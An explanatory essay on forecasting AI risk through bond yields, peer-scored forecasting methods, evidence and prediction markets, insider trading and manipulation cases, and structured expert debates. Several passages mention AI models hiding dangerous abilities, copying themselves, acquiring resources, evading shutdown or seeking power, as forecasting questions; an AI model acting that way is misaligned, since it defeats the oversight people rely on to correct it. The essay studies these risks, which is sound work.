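When investors buy bonds, they pay now and are repaid later. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that the bond market already contains a forecast of AI. People have less reason to save today if they expect to be much richer or dead in 20 years. If many investors expected either, borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract savings.

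The simplest version of the argument uses an equation called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here *r* is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to shift their spending from one year to another. The term ρ measures impatience, and the chance of dying adds to it. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, then growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%. Chow and colleagues define transformative AI that goes well as technology that makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year. With the same ρ and σ, growth of 30% would give a real rate of 31%. A 5% annual risk of extinction would add about 5 percentage points to the real rate.

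Unlike an extinction contract, a bond can reflect the risk of extinction in its price without having to pay out in the disaster. When investors think it more likely that nobody will be alive to be repaid, they pay less for the bond today, and its yield rises.

Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates using inflation-linked government bonds and long-run forecasts from 89 countries. Higher expected growth was associated with higher real rates, and in the US, UK, Canada and Australia higher rates preceded higher growth. But the data cover only a few decades, and no country in them has ever grown by close to 30% a year.

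The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in a 2023 online post, when real interest rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. They offered two explanations: transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years, or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. The rate alone cannot show which is right. It also cannot show whether investors expect a boom or extinction, since either expectation would raise it.

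Several economists doubt that rates would rise. The Ramsey rule leaves out uncertainty, and Chow and colleagues accept that people might save more and push rates down if AI made their future incomes much less predictable. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues concede a version of this point, which is that if growth brings new kinds of goods that people badly want, an extra dollar stays valuable and people keep saving.

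Inequality could matter even more. Caleb Maresca of New York University modelled an economy in which people differ in wealth and income. In his baseline, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to almost zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Andrews and Farboodi explain that if the gains from AI go to people who own risky assets, the households whose saving determines the price of safe bonds may expect to become poorer and so save more, which could push the safe rate down.

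Tests of how bond markets react to AI news have mostly found the opposite of what the Ramsey rule predicts. Andrews and Farboodi studied US government bond yields around the dates of 30 model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI from November 2022 to December 2025. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls came mostly around releases when Metaculus' median forecast date for general AI moved earlier.

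In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the annual chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or abundance) by 0.098 points. It would be strange for investors to see a surprisingly good AI model and conclude that AI will change less than they had thought, so something like Maresca's mechanism may explain the result better. Another possibility is that good AI news improves the government's finances and makes its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously, but that their data can't show what investors think it will do.

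The result also depends on which releases you count. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reproduced the fall in yields but found that yields rose by roughly 0.1 percentage points around the typical release of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. With those releases included, the total effect was hard to distinguish from zero.

Real interest rates have risen. Estimates of the US natural rate, the level where real short-term rates would settle once temporary disturbances had passed, have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) added up the changes in four such estimates over the three-day periods around AI releases and found that each fell by a total of between 0.23 and 0.35 points. News about government deficits explained about a fifth of the rise, and the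 rest remains unexplained. They warn that the sample is short and that they may have misclassified some events.

Central bankers disagree about whether AI raises or lowers the natural rate of interest. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised his estimate modestly because of higher productivity, while its chair, Kevin Warsh, argues that AI will hold down inflation, which would allow lower rates. Interest rates do have an advantage over Polymarket contracts, because manipulating the US bond market would be far more expensive. But until economists agree on the direction of AI's effect, nobody can infer a date for AGI from interest rates.

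### Bayesian truth serum

The remaining remedies don't need an outcome, because the sponsor pays people according to what other people say. In 2004 Dražen Prelec, a psychologist and economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed a method called the Bayesian truth serum. Each person answers a question and predicts how many others will give each answer. The sponsor pays them for accurate predictions and adds a bonus if their own answer is more common than the group predicted.

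Suppose 100 AI researchers say whether current tests could detect a model that was hiding dangerous abilities, and each predicts how many of the group will give each answer. Forty say no, but the average prediction (Prelec uses the geometric mean) was 25, so everyone who said no gets a bonus of ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47 points. Sixty say yes, but the average prediction was 75, so each of them loses 0.22 points.

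Honest answers earn more because people treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. A researcher who privately doubts the tests will suspect that more colleagues share the doubt than the group realises, so they should expect their honest answer to be the surprisingly common one. Prelec's proof assumes a large group of people who start with the same beliefs and differ only in what they have since learned.

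Karger and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Frank and others in which the method made people more honest in online surveys. But honest opinions can be wrong, and if all 100 researchers rely on the same flawed experiment, their answers will all repeat its error. A faction can also manipulate the method by agreeing to answer no and to predict that almost nobody else will, since both steps increase the bonus for answering no.

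### Reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues' method is simpler. The organiser recruits forecasters with excellent records, divides them into two teams that don't communicate, and rewards each person according to how closely they predict the other team's median forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer becomes a focal point, the natural one for them all to choose.

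Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other can also settle on a careless answer. In an example from Karger and colleagues, three people forecast how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century, and win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all do serious modelling and answer 500 million, all do a quick search and answer 100 million, or all answer zero. In each case, anyone who changed their answer alone would lose the prize. But if everyone knows that at least one of the three always does the serious modelling, the others can win only by doing it too.

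Two studies tested reciprocal scoring. In a randomised experiment on questions whose answers could be checked, people scored this way were as accurate as people rewarded under a proper scoring rule, and both groups beat a control group with no incentive to be accurate. In the other study, superforecasters predicted one another's estimates of how 13 US government policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. Their forecasts converged, and Karger and colleagues think the resulting ranking of the policies looks sensible in hindsight.

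The experiment is good evidence that the method makes people try. But it used questions on which careful research leads people towards the same answer, and the risk of extinction from AI may not be such a question. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI's gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad only a 2.3% chance. Under reciprocal scoring, a member who privately thought the chance was 20%, and knew how the others thought, would have scored best by entering about 2%. Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records have little reason to expect bias in one another, but the tournament shows that such forecasters can share a bias.

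Private knowledge causes a similar problem, because forecasters can expect to score better by ignoring anything the other team doesn't know. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of discovering a fact, the chance that the whole team misses it is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5%. This doesn't help with secrets, since an employee of an AI company who has seen an unpublished safety test would still expect to score better by leaving it out of their forecast.

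### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan and colleagues turned the idea into a market. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market has a fixed chance of closing, say 5%. The last forecast then takes the place of the outcome, and the sponsor pays each earlier forecaster for how much closer they moved the forecast to the last one. The last few forecasters get a flat fee, because the incentives don't work so close to the end.

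The payment uses the same logarithmic score as Hanson's market maker. With *b* at 100, if someone moves the forecast from 50% to 70% and the last person says 80%, the sponsor pays them 100 × (0.8 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.3/0.5)) = $16.70. If the last person says 50%, the person who made that move loses $8.72. Accounts settle once the market closes, so the market can cover questions about the year 2100 or about extinction.

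The last forecast is a good substitute for the truth only if the person making it knows more than the people before them. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof requires a large pool of fully rational people who start from the same assumptions and whose pieces of evidence are independent once you know the truth. Ordinary prediction markets need much the same conditions to guarantee honesty, but they are also settled by an actual outcome, so forecasters lose if the crowd is wrong.

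AI forecasters mostly read the same papers and test results, so their evidence is far from independent. If the crowd has misread a result, the last forecaster probably has too, and everyone still gets paid. Everyone repeating the opening forecast is also an equilibrium. Forecasters earn nothing that way, so they have a reason to avoid it, but because it can happen, agreement alone proves little. The random ending makes it hard to wait and rig the final forecast, though someone with many accounts would have a better chance.

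Nobody seems to have tested this design. Srinivasan and colleagues report mixed results from tests of related methods that pay people for matching their peers. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) criticizes the broader idea of settling a market on its own prices, arguing that the contract is then a bubble with no underlying value. It mentions one case, the Many Labs 2 markets, where the organisers paid out on the final prices because the replications that traders had bet on took much longer than planned. Those prices proved fairly accurate, but the traders had expected the replications to determine their payouts, so this is not evidence that a market can work without an outcome.

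### Paying for evidence

Another weakness of prices is that they don't reveal anyone's reasons. To address this, *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes a market in which traders can earn money by submitting evidence as well as by betting.

The market again uses Hanson's formula, but *b* shrinks as good evidence accumulates, and whoever supplied the evidence is paid for the reduction. If the price is 50 cents and Jonas submits a test result that lowers *b* from 100 to 90, he receives 10 × ln 2 = $6.90 whatever the outcome, without placing a bet. At a price of 95 cents, he could expect only about $2, so the market pays most for evidence when traders are most uncertain. The starting value of *b* caps the sponsor's loss, at the same $69.30 as before for a yes-or-no question.

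The question's ordinary outcome settles the bets if it has one, and otherwise the evidence does. Hossain and colleagues' main example is a market on which of two AI models is better at some task, with test questions as the evidence. The market closes after a set number of test questions, and a lottery then picks the winner, with better odds for the model that answered more of them correctly.

The lottery is meant to discourage traders from hiding evidence that hurts their bets. The organiser can make it more random, so that hiding a few questions hardly changes the odds. Suppose there are 100 questions, and model A gets 70 right and model B gets 50. At one setting, A wins the lottery 88% of the time, but the paper's formula puts no useful limit on how far someone who holds ten of the questions could shift those odds. At a setting ten times more random, that person could shift them by at most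 5 percentage points, but A would win only 55% of the time. The price would then be close to 50 cents even if everyone knew that A was better. Hossain and colleagues reply that readers can ignore the price and look at the evidence. That is true, but the market is then mainly a way of paying for a test.

Traders might also submit false or worthless evidence. Hossain and colleagues considered asking other traders to check it, but those traders may have bets too. They propose that a language model accept or reject each item, and that anyone who disagrees can stake money on a challenge, losing the money if the model doesn't change its decision. They acknowledge that this makes the model a single point of failure. The danger is greater on questions about AI risk, where the model might be made by the company under scrutiny, and where a trader could study the model to learn what it accepts.

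The paper contains proofs but reports no trial of the design. The design suits comparisons in which each piece of evidence clearly favours one side, such as a test question that one model answers and the other doesn't. Few findings about catastrophic risk are that clear. When a model misbehaves in a laboratory test, one expert may count it as evidence of danger and another as evidence that testing works, and someone would have to decide between them before the market could count the result.

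## Inside information and manipulation

In an evidence market, Jonas could earn $6.90 for submitting a test result if he was free to share it. But much of the best evidence on AI is in company files, and the people who have read it have promised to keep it secret. An ordinary prediction market lets them profit from it anyway, because traders don't have to reveal their evidence. An employee who knows that a model has failed a safety test can bet on a delayed launch, and the bet will move the price.

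### Why some people want insiders to trade

In 1966 the law professor Henry Manne argued that insider trading does some good, because it moves a company's share price towards its true value sooner. Hanson and others have similarly argued that if the purpose of a prediction market is to produce information, the people who know most should be trading in it. Shayne Coplan, Polymarket's chief executive, said that his site "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market", according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. Finance Magnates' *Inside the Prediction Markets* reports that Nic Carter, a cryptocurrency investor, considers insider trading a built-in feature of these markets that no amount of discipline will remove.

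A prediction market's public price can be far off when only insiders have the relevant data. Polymarket traders bet on who would be Google's most-searched person of 2025 and gave the eventual winner, the singer D4vd, almost no chance. Google's staff had access to the search data. Insurance Journal's *Google Engineer Charged With Insider Trading on Polymarket* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse a Google engineer, Michele Spagnuolo, of looking up the answer and making about $1.2 million. Outsiders betting on an unpublished AI safety test could be just as wrong.

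But Spagnuolo's alleged profit depended on other people staying wrong. Insiders make the most money by buying quietly, before the price reflects what they know, and they have no reason to explain their trades afterwards.

### The case against

Ordinary traders lose money to insiders, and these losses can drive them out of a market. Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom worked out how in 1985. Suppose a dealer quotes prices for a contract that pays $1 if an AI company releases a model this month, and outsiders put the chance at 50%. One trader in ten is an employee who knows the answer, and the rest buy or sell at random. If the release is coming, 55% of orders will be to buy. If it isn't, 45% will be. A buy order therefore raises the probability to 55%, and the dealer has to charge 55 cents to break even. By the same reasoning, the dealer can pay sellers only 45 cents.

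If four traders in ten are insiders, the quotes widen to 30 and 70 cents. Outsiders then have even more reason to leave, which raises the proportion of insiders again. An automated market maker would keep trading because its sponsor has agreed to bear the losses. With *b* at 100 and an opening price of 50 cents, the sponsor would lose at most $69.30, which might be a low price for an AI company's secret. But outsiders would have little reason to research a question that an insider could answer at any moment. The market price would be very accurate if an insider had traded and poor otherwise, and an observer couldn't tell whether one had.

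Insiders can also profit by causing the event they bet on. Representative Ritchie Torres warned that officials who bet would have "a perverse incentive to push for policies that will line your pockets", according to the Washington Examiner's *A look at the bills to rein in prediction markets*. An engineer who bet on a late launch could delay it by finding one more bug to fix. Someone with access to a dangerous model who bet on a safety incident could cause one, which would be much worse.

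Insider betting can also reveal information that should stay secret. If employees bet that an unreleased model would pass a threshold for dangerous cyber skills, anyone who wanted to steal the model would learn this from the market price. The employees would also be breaking their duty of confidence, and they could not defend this by saying they had warned anybody.

### The OpenAI dismissal

In February 2026, WIRED reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using the company's confidential information on prediction markets such as Polymarket. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, first told staff about the firing in an internal note, and the company did not name the employee or describe the trades, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Use of Confidential Data on Prediction Markets*.

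WIRED also cited an analysis by the financial data firm Unusual Whales, which flagged 77 suspicious positions on OpenAI-related events since 2023. The positions were held in 60 wallets, cryptocurrency accounts that need not carry the owner's name. Gizmodo reports that the positions included bets on the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. Before OpenAI launched its web browser in 2025, 13 new wallets bet a total of $309,486 on the launch date. All 13 had been opened within 40 hours of the announcement.

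None of this shows who made the bets. No public evidence links the dismissed employee to any of the 60 wallets. The 13 wallets might belong to a single trader, since one person can open several. Launch dates also leak through business partners, journalists and event invitations. A fair test would also count the new wallets that bet on the wrong date, because some new wallets will win by luck.

Even if every flagged trader worked at OpenAI, the public learned very little from their bets. The bets that Gizmodo describes were on product releases, which OpenAI was about to announce anyway. Insiders can bet only on the contracts that exchanges list, and few of those are about danger. The winnings may also be too small to tempt insiders, since Bloomberg Government's *Prediction Market Bets Amplify Rumor-Fueled Risks for Companies* found smaller winnings on company events than on politics or sports.

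OpenAI's policy explicitly bans employees from using confidential information on prediction markets. Few other firms had such a rule in March, when Semafor asked more than 100 of them (*Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets*, 2026). Google declined to comment then, but after Spagnuolo's arrest in May it called such bets a serious breach of its policies. Apple restricted its employees' participation in prediction markets in November, according to AppleInsider's *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets* (2026). Even without a specific rule, employees who bet on company secrets can breach their existing duty of confidentiality, according to Gibson Dunn's *The CFTC Advises Prediction Market Users*.

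### What US law and the exchanges allow

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates US prediction markets, and the main rule it uses against insiders is Rule 180.1, which bans fraud and manipulation. Legal 500's *Prediction Markets And Market Misconduct* (2026) explains that trading on secrets is usually illegal only if the trader deceptively obtained or used confidential information in breach of a duty to its source. Futures markets have always relied on traders' private knowledge, for instance when a grain company hedges on the basis of its own stocks. As long as it doesn't mislead anyone or manipulate the price, an AI company might therefore be free to bet on its own unpublished results even when its employees are not.

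Three cases from 2026 show how the CFTC applies the law:

- Gabriel Perez, who operated the White House teleprompter, bet on which words President Trump would use in speeches he had already seen. He gave up $107,539 in profits, paid a $65,000 penalty and accepted a three-year trading ban.
- George Santos, a former congressman, bet on whether he would attend the State of the Union address and made misleading public statements to move the price. He also settled.
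- Gannon Ken Van Dyke, an army master sergeant, allegedly made more than $400,000 by betting on the US operation to capture Venezuela's president, which he knew about in advance. He pleaded not guilty, and the court set his trial for 7 December.

In Van Dyke's case the CFTC used the "Eddie Murphy Rule" for the first time, according to Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026*. The rule bars government employees and others who have confidential government information from trading on it. It would probably cover officials who see the results of government tests on unreleased AI models.

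Lawyers disagree about how far these powers reach. An April report by the Congressional Research Service, summarised by Legis1, found that existing law probably covers insider trading on prediction markets, but unevenly. De Silva (2026) argues in *CFTC Trading Rule Can't Police Prediction Markets Yet* that Rule 180.1 can't yet be used against it. Prosecutors can also use the wire fraud statute, which applies even if a contract isn't a regulated product, and they have charged Spagnuolo under it.

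Kalshi's own rules are stricter. They forbid trading by anyone who has material non-public information about an event, could get it through their position, or can influence the outcome. An OpenAI engineer who could look up a launch date may not bet on it, even if they haven't looked. Kalshi has also said it will ask users to name their employer before they trade in sensitive markets, but it will usually check the answer only if a trade looks suspicious, according to Mondaq's *The House Always Wins*. Kalshi opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and says it passed that number in the first quarter of 2026, according to ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026).

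Congress may ban some contracts. The Block's *Senate passes 'Death Bets Act' to ban prediction market contracts* (2026) reports that on 19 November the Senate passed the DEATH BETS Act, which would ban contracts tied to death, terrorism, assassination and war. The House has to approve it before the session ends on 3 January. The Act would probably ban a contract on an AI disaster that kills a million people, which would leave US exchanges with questions about proxies such as benchmark scores.

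The CFTC is also rewriting its rules. It published a final rule on data reporting in November, and by then it had sent the White House another final rule on its oversight of prediction markets, according to *CFTC's Prediction Market Plan Under White House Review* (Jarvis, 2026). On 3 December it proposed further rules on marketing and incentives. More than a dozen states have taken action against Kalshi under their gambling laws, and the CFTC is suing several states to stop them.

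### Long-shot bets on Polymarket

For *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets*, published in April 2026, the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a research and campaigning group, looked for insider trading across the whole of Polymarket. It examined long shots, meaning bets of at least $2,500 at 35 cents or less. If prices are accurate, no more than 35% of these bets should win. Only 14% did, but the figure was 25% in political markets and 52% in markets on military and defence events. In the hours before the US struck Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, traders placed 19 winning long shots worth $164,292.

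An August follow-up, Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk*, tried to separate probable insiders from professional gamblers. It sorted 12,355 wallets, which had placed 78,496 long shots, by how they bet. The researchers called wallets "Orcas" if they bet on only one or two types of market and won at least 75% of their long shots. Of the 556 Orcas, 152 had bet on military events and together won more than $8 million. More than half of the Orcas placed their first long shot within two days of opening an account.

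Orcas earned an average return of 132%, while large traders and bots lost 1 or 2%. This comparison proves little, because the researchers selected Orcas for winning. Luck also produces good records. If 1,000 people each make two fair bets at 30 cents, about 90 will win both. Bets on the same event win or lose together, so 19 winning bets on one air strike are much weaker evidence than wins on 19 separate events. Some traders may also be good at tracking ships and aircraft.

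The 52% success rate in military markets is harder to explain away, since it counts losing wallets as well as winning ones. But the researchers could not identify the people behind the wallets without a subpoena, because the money often led to firms that pool thousands of customers' funds.

The August study also found that large traders and bots tended to bet after Orcas had, apparently by watching Polymarket's public records. This gives Manne and Hanson some support, because it suggests that inside information spreads quickly into prices. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective instead wants to ban the riskiest markets, because a foreign army can read the same records. Its April study found the strongest signs of insider trading in markets where a group or institution decides the outcome, because many people know the outcome in advance. An AI company's product launch fits that description.

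### Who would manipulate a price on AI

A manipulator trades to move the price and accepts a loss on the contract. An AI company about to sell shares would like a low price on a contract about serious safety incidents, and a group campaigning for a pause would like a high one. A price above 20 cents on the power-grid contract triggered new safeguards, so anyone who would have to pay for them could save money by holding the price at 19 cents.

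Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter tested manipulation in a laboratory in 2006. Their traders bought and sold an asset worth 0, 40 or 100, and each had a clue that ruled out one of the wrong values. In some sessions, the researchers paid half of the traders extra for higher prices. These traders made higher offers, but the others changed the prices at which they would trade, and the market was as accurate as it was without the extra payments.

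A 2009 model by Hanson and Oprea shows how a manipulator can improve a market's accuracy. Other traders correct for the manipulation they expect. The part they can't predict attracts better-informed traders, just as noise traders' losses do. This requires a trader who can find out the truth for less than they stand to win and has enough money to trade against the manipulator. In a 2013 experiment by Cary Deck, Shengle Lin and Porter, well-funded manipulators with strong incentives could make prices useless to observers.

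Election markets have mostly recovered from attempts to manipulate them. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf studied several decades of betting on US presidential elections and also placed random bets of their own on the Iowa Electronic Markets in 2000. They found that prices soon returned to roughly their earlier levels. But in the 2012 election, David Rothschild and Rajiv Sethi found that a single trader on the exchange Intrade had placed about a third of the money bet on Mitt Romney in the last two weeks, and lost around $4 million. Romney's price stayed higher on Intrade than on a rival exchange. The trader may have been trying to manipulate the price, or may have simply been confident that Romney would win.

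### The same test on a thin market

Suppose a contract pays $1 if an AI company reports a serious safety incident this year. The true chance is 20%, the price is 20 cents, and the market uses Hanson's formula. Lena wants the company to look safe, so she buys "no" shares until the price of "yes" falls to 5 cents. The table shows what this costs her and what a trader who knows the true chance can expect to earn by moving the price back to 20 cents.

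| *b* | Lena pays | Lena's expected loss | Expected profit from correcting her | Sponsor's maximum loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $139 | $14 | $14 | $161 |
| 10,000 | $13,863 | $1,398 | $1,398 | $16,094 |

With *b* at 100, nobody will spend a day on research for $14, so the false price could last for months. A profit of $1,398 might attract a specialist, and Lena's losses would then fund a more accurate price, as Hanson and Oprea describe. But if she pushed the price down again every week for a year, her expected loss would be about $73,000, which is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions. Readers would still see the wrong price for part of every week.

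A field experiment suggests that manipulation is a realistic worry. Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi (2025) randomly pushed prices up or down in 817 markets on Manifold, a play-money site. The effects faded but were still visible 60 days later. Markets with more traders or an outside source of probabilities were harder to manipulate. A market on one company's safety incidents would often have few traders and no such source.

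Inside information makes manipulation harder to correct, because traders who know that employees sometimes bet may mistake Lena's purchases for good news from inside the company and leave the price alone. Kalshi's rules bar actual insiders, who are best placed to see that she is wrong. On long-dated contracts, a manipulator may meet no resistance. If someone pushed the ten-year disaster contract to 10 cents while government bonds paid 4%, a trader who put the risk below about 15% would do better to buy bonds than to correct the price.

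### A few large traders

Critics also object that a price can make a few rich people's opinions look like the judgement of a crowd. Before the 2024 presidential election, a French trader using several accounts bet more than $30 million on Donald Trump through Polymarket. Trump's price there was well above his chances in most poll-based forecasts. Journalists quoted that price as the market's view, and few of their readers could have known how much one man's bets had affected it.

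He said he had commissioned his own polls, and he won tens of millions of dollars, so a price that depends on one trader can still be well founded. He also stood to lose a fortune if he was wrong, unlike a rich person who buys advertisements. But the objection is stronger for AI, because many of the wealthiest people with firm views about it also own shares in AI companies. An exchange could help by publishing, next to each contract's price, the share of the contract that its largest accounts hold.

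### Disclosure and whistleblowing

Employees and companies have lawful ways to disclose the same information. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The act protects employees who work on such risks if they warn the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public, even if the company has broken no law.

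That last protection addresses a complaint that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made in a 2024 open letter. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, whereas many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. A 2016 federal law has the same weakness. It lets people reveal trade secrets in confidence to the government or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of the law.

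A whistleblower's disclosure comes with evidence that others can check and act on. If a whistleblower reports that a model helped a tester plan an attack, a regulator can ask to see the transcript. If an insider traded on the same information, other traders would see only a price change, such as a rise from 20 to 35 cents. Unlike insider trading, whistleblowing also doesn't take money from people who know less. The US Securities and Exchange Commission even pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects in large cases, but only for breaches of securities law.

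Disclosure has weaknesses too. California keeps the incident reports confidential, and companies may redact trade secrets from what they publish, so outsiders could learn less than they would from a market price. A whistleblower also risks their career by making a claim that officials may ignore, while a trader can act within minutes without being publicly named. Markets have the greatest advantage when many employees share a vague worry that no statute requires anyone to report.

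A company could collect those worries lawfully by running a prediction market for its staff and publishing the prices. Employees trading with permission would not be misusing company secrets, and using play money with prizes would remove most of the temptation to cause an incident. But the company would choose the questions and could close the market when the prices became embarrassing. Staff might also suspect that their managers could see who was betting on a disaster.

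## Structured disagreement about AI risk

Nobody has held a science court on AI. The nearest evidence on how one would go comes from two projects in which people with opposing views of AI risk argued under set rules. The Forecasting Research Institute ran both, starting with the 2022 tournament whose forecasters were surprised by AI's progress in mathematics.

### A tournament with rewards for persuasion

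The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament lasted from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts. Participants first forecast alone. Superforecasters and experts then discussed the questions in separate groups before the organisers put them into mixed teams. At the end, each team read another team's arguments, and everyone could revise their forecasts.

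The groups stayed far apart on AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and a 12% chance that it would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median superforecaster gave 0.38% and 2.13%. Their short-term forecasts were much closer. Experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. Both dates were too late, and the five-year difference between them can hardly explain the eightfold gap in the extinction forecasts.

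In comments on an Astral Codex Ten post about the results, several participants blamed shallow discussion. One recalled leaving after a round in which nobody on the team, including the commenter, started a discussion. Another estimated that a third of their group took part and remembered a member who thought humanity could die out only if God decided it. Some thought the sceptics knew too little about AI risk, while one thought most of the worried participants understood machine learning only superficially. People who comment on a blog may be unusually dissatisfied, but these commenters agreed that the organisers asked about too many subjects for anyone to discuss them in depth.

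A biology expert couldn't persuade superforecasters that engineered diseases were a serious threat, partly because the tournament's rules restricted dangerous information. A public hearing on AI would have the same difficulty whenever the best evidence of a danger also showed how to cause it.

### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute responded with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. The method comes from experimental psychology. In the 1980s, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had conflicting results on whether people work harder towards goals they helped to set, so they designed four experiments together and found why their results differed. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes et al., 2025) tested rival theories about politics and open-mindedness in two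 studies of 6,181 people.

No experiment can test whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, so participants in the AI project looked for cruxes. These were mostly questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the two groups, each of 11 people. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who, in the tournament, had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1%. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of them. The groups argued about "existential catastrophe", defined as either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or annual world output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

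During April and May 2023, participants debated on a private forum and proposed cruxes. Every two weeks, each sceptic had a video call with a member of the concerned group, in which they had to summarise each other's views. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and intervened when discussions turned combative. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Sceptics had essays to read on why AI might be dangerous and could question specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Rosenberg and colleagues mention no equivalent preparation for the concerned group, so the project was a better test of whether sceptics could be won over than of whether concerned participants could be.

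| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

After eight weeks, the most worried sceptic was still less worried than the least worried member of the concerned group. Argument may not explain even the small changes in their forecasts. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4 that March. Only one of the six cited something like an argument, which was a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one changed a forecast to correct a typing error.

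Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main cause of the disagreement. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg et al., Forecasting Research Institute) describes a final survey in which each side listed the other's best arguments. These lists mostly matched what the other side had written for itself, but the sceptics left out the first item on the concerned group's list, that humanity's survival would require many things to go right. The paper supports that item with a remark from one participant, so it may not have been central to the debate. The paper also acknowledges that being able to summarise an argument is a fairly low standard of understanding.

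### What would change their minds

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and turned the best into forecasting questions. For each question, everyone estimated the chance that the answer would be yes and the risk of catastrophe if it was. The researchers used these estimates to work out the risk if the answer was no.

The strongest crux was whether METR, or a group like it, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with two participants they call Yael and Blake.

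| | Yael (concerned) | Blake (sceptic) | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 22.9% | 0.2% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if METR says yes | 30.5% | 0.2% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if METR says no | 19.4% | 0.2% | 19.2 points |
| Chance that METR says yes | 31.5% | 15% | |

A yes would widen the gap between Yael and Blake, because Yael would become much more worried while Blake would barely change, and a no would narrow it. If we average their forecasts and give a yes a 22% chance, the expected gap is about 21.7 points, one point less than now. On the logarithmic scale that Rosenberg and colleagues use, the expected reduction in disagreement is about 5%.

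Even this modest figure depends on the compromise. Forecasters whose estimates are consistent can't expect new evidence to move them in a particular direction. If they did, they would already have changed their estimates. On Yael's figures, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points. On Blake's, it shrinks by nearly two points, because he can expect the answer to bring Yael closer to his view.

The table shows how the answers to seven questions would change the disagreement between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant. A minus sign means they would disagree less.

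| Question (by 2030 unless stated) | Chance of yes: concerned | Chance of yes: sceptics | Expected change in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | −5.4% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | −2.1% |
| A developer tries to disable an expensive AI system because it sought power | 30% | 5% | −2.0% |
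| The US economy grows by an average of 4% a year or more | 25% | 10% | −0.1% |
| Experts picked by the concerned group say the problem of giving AI safe goals is solved in principle | 5% | 5% | +2.0% |
| The world economy grows by more than 15% in one year (by 2070) | 43% | 2% | +5.3% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | +10.3% |

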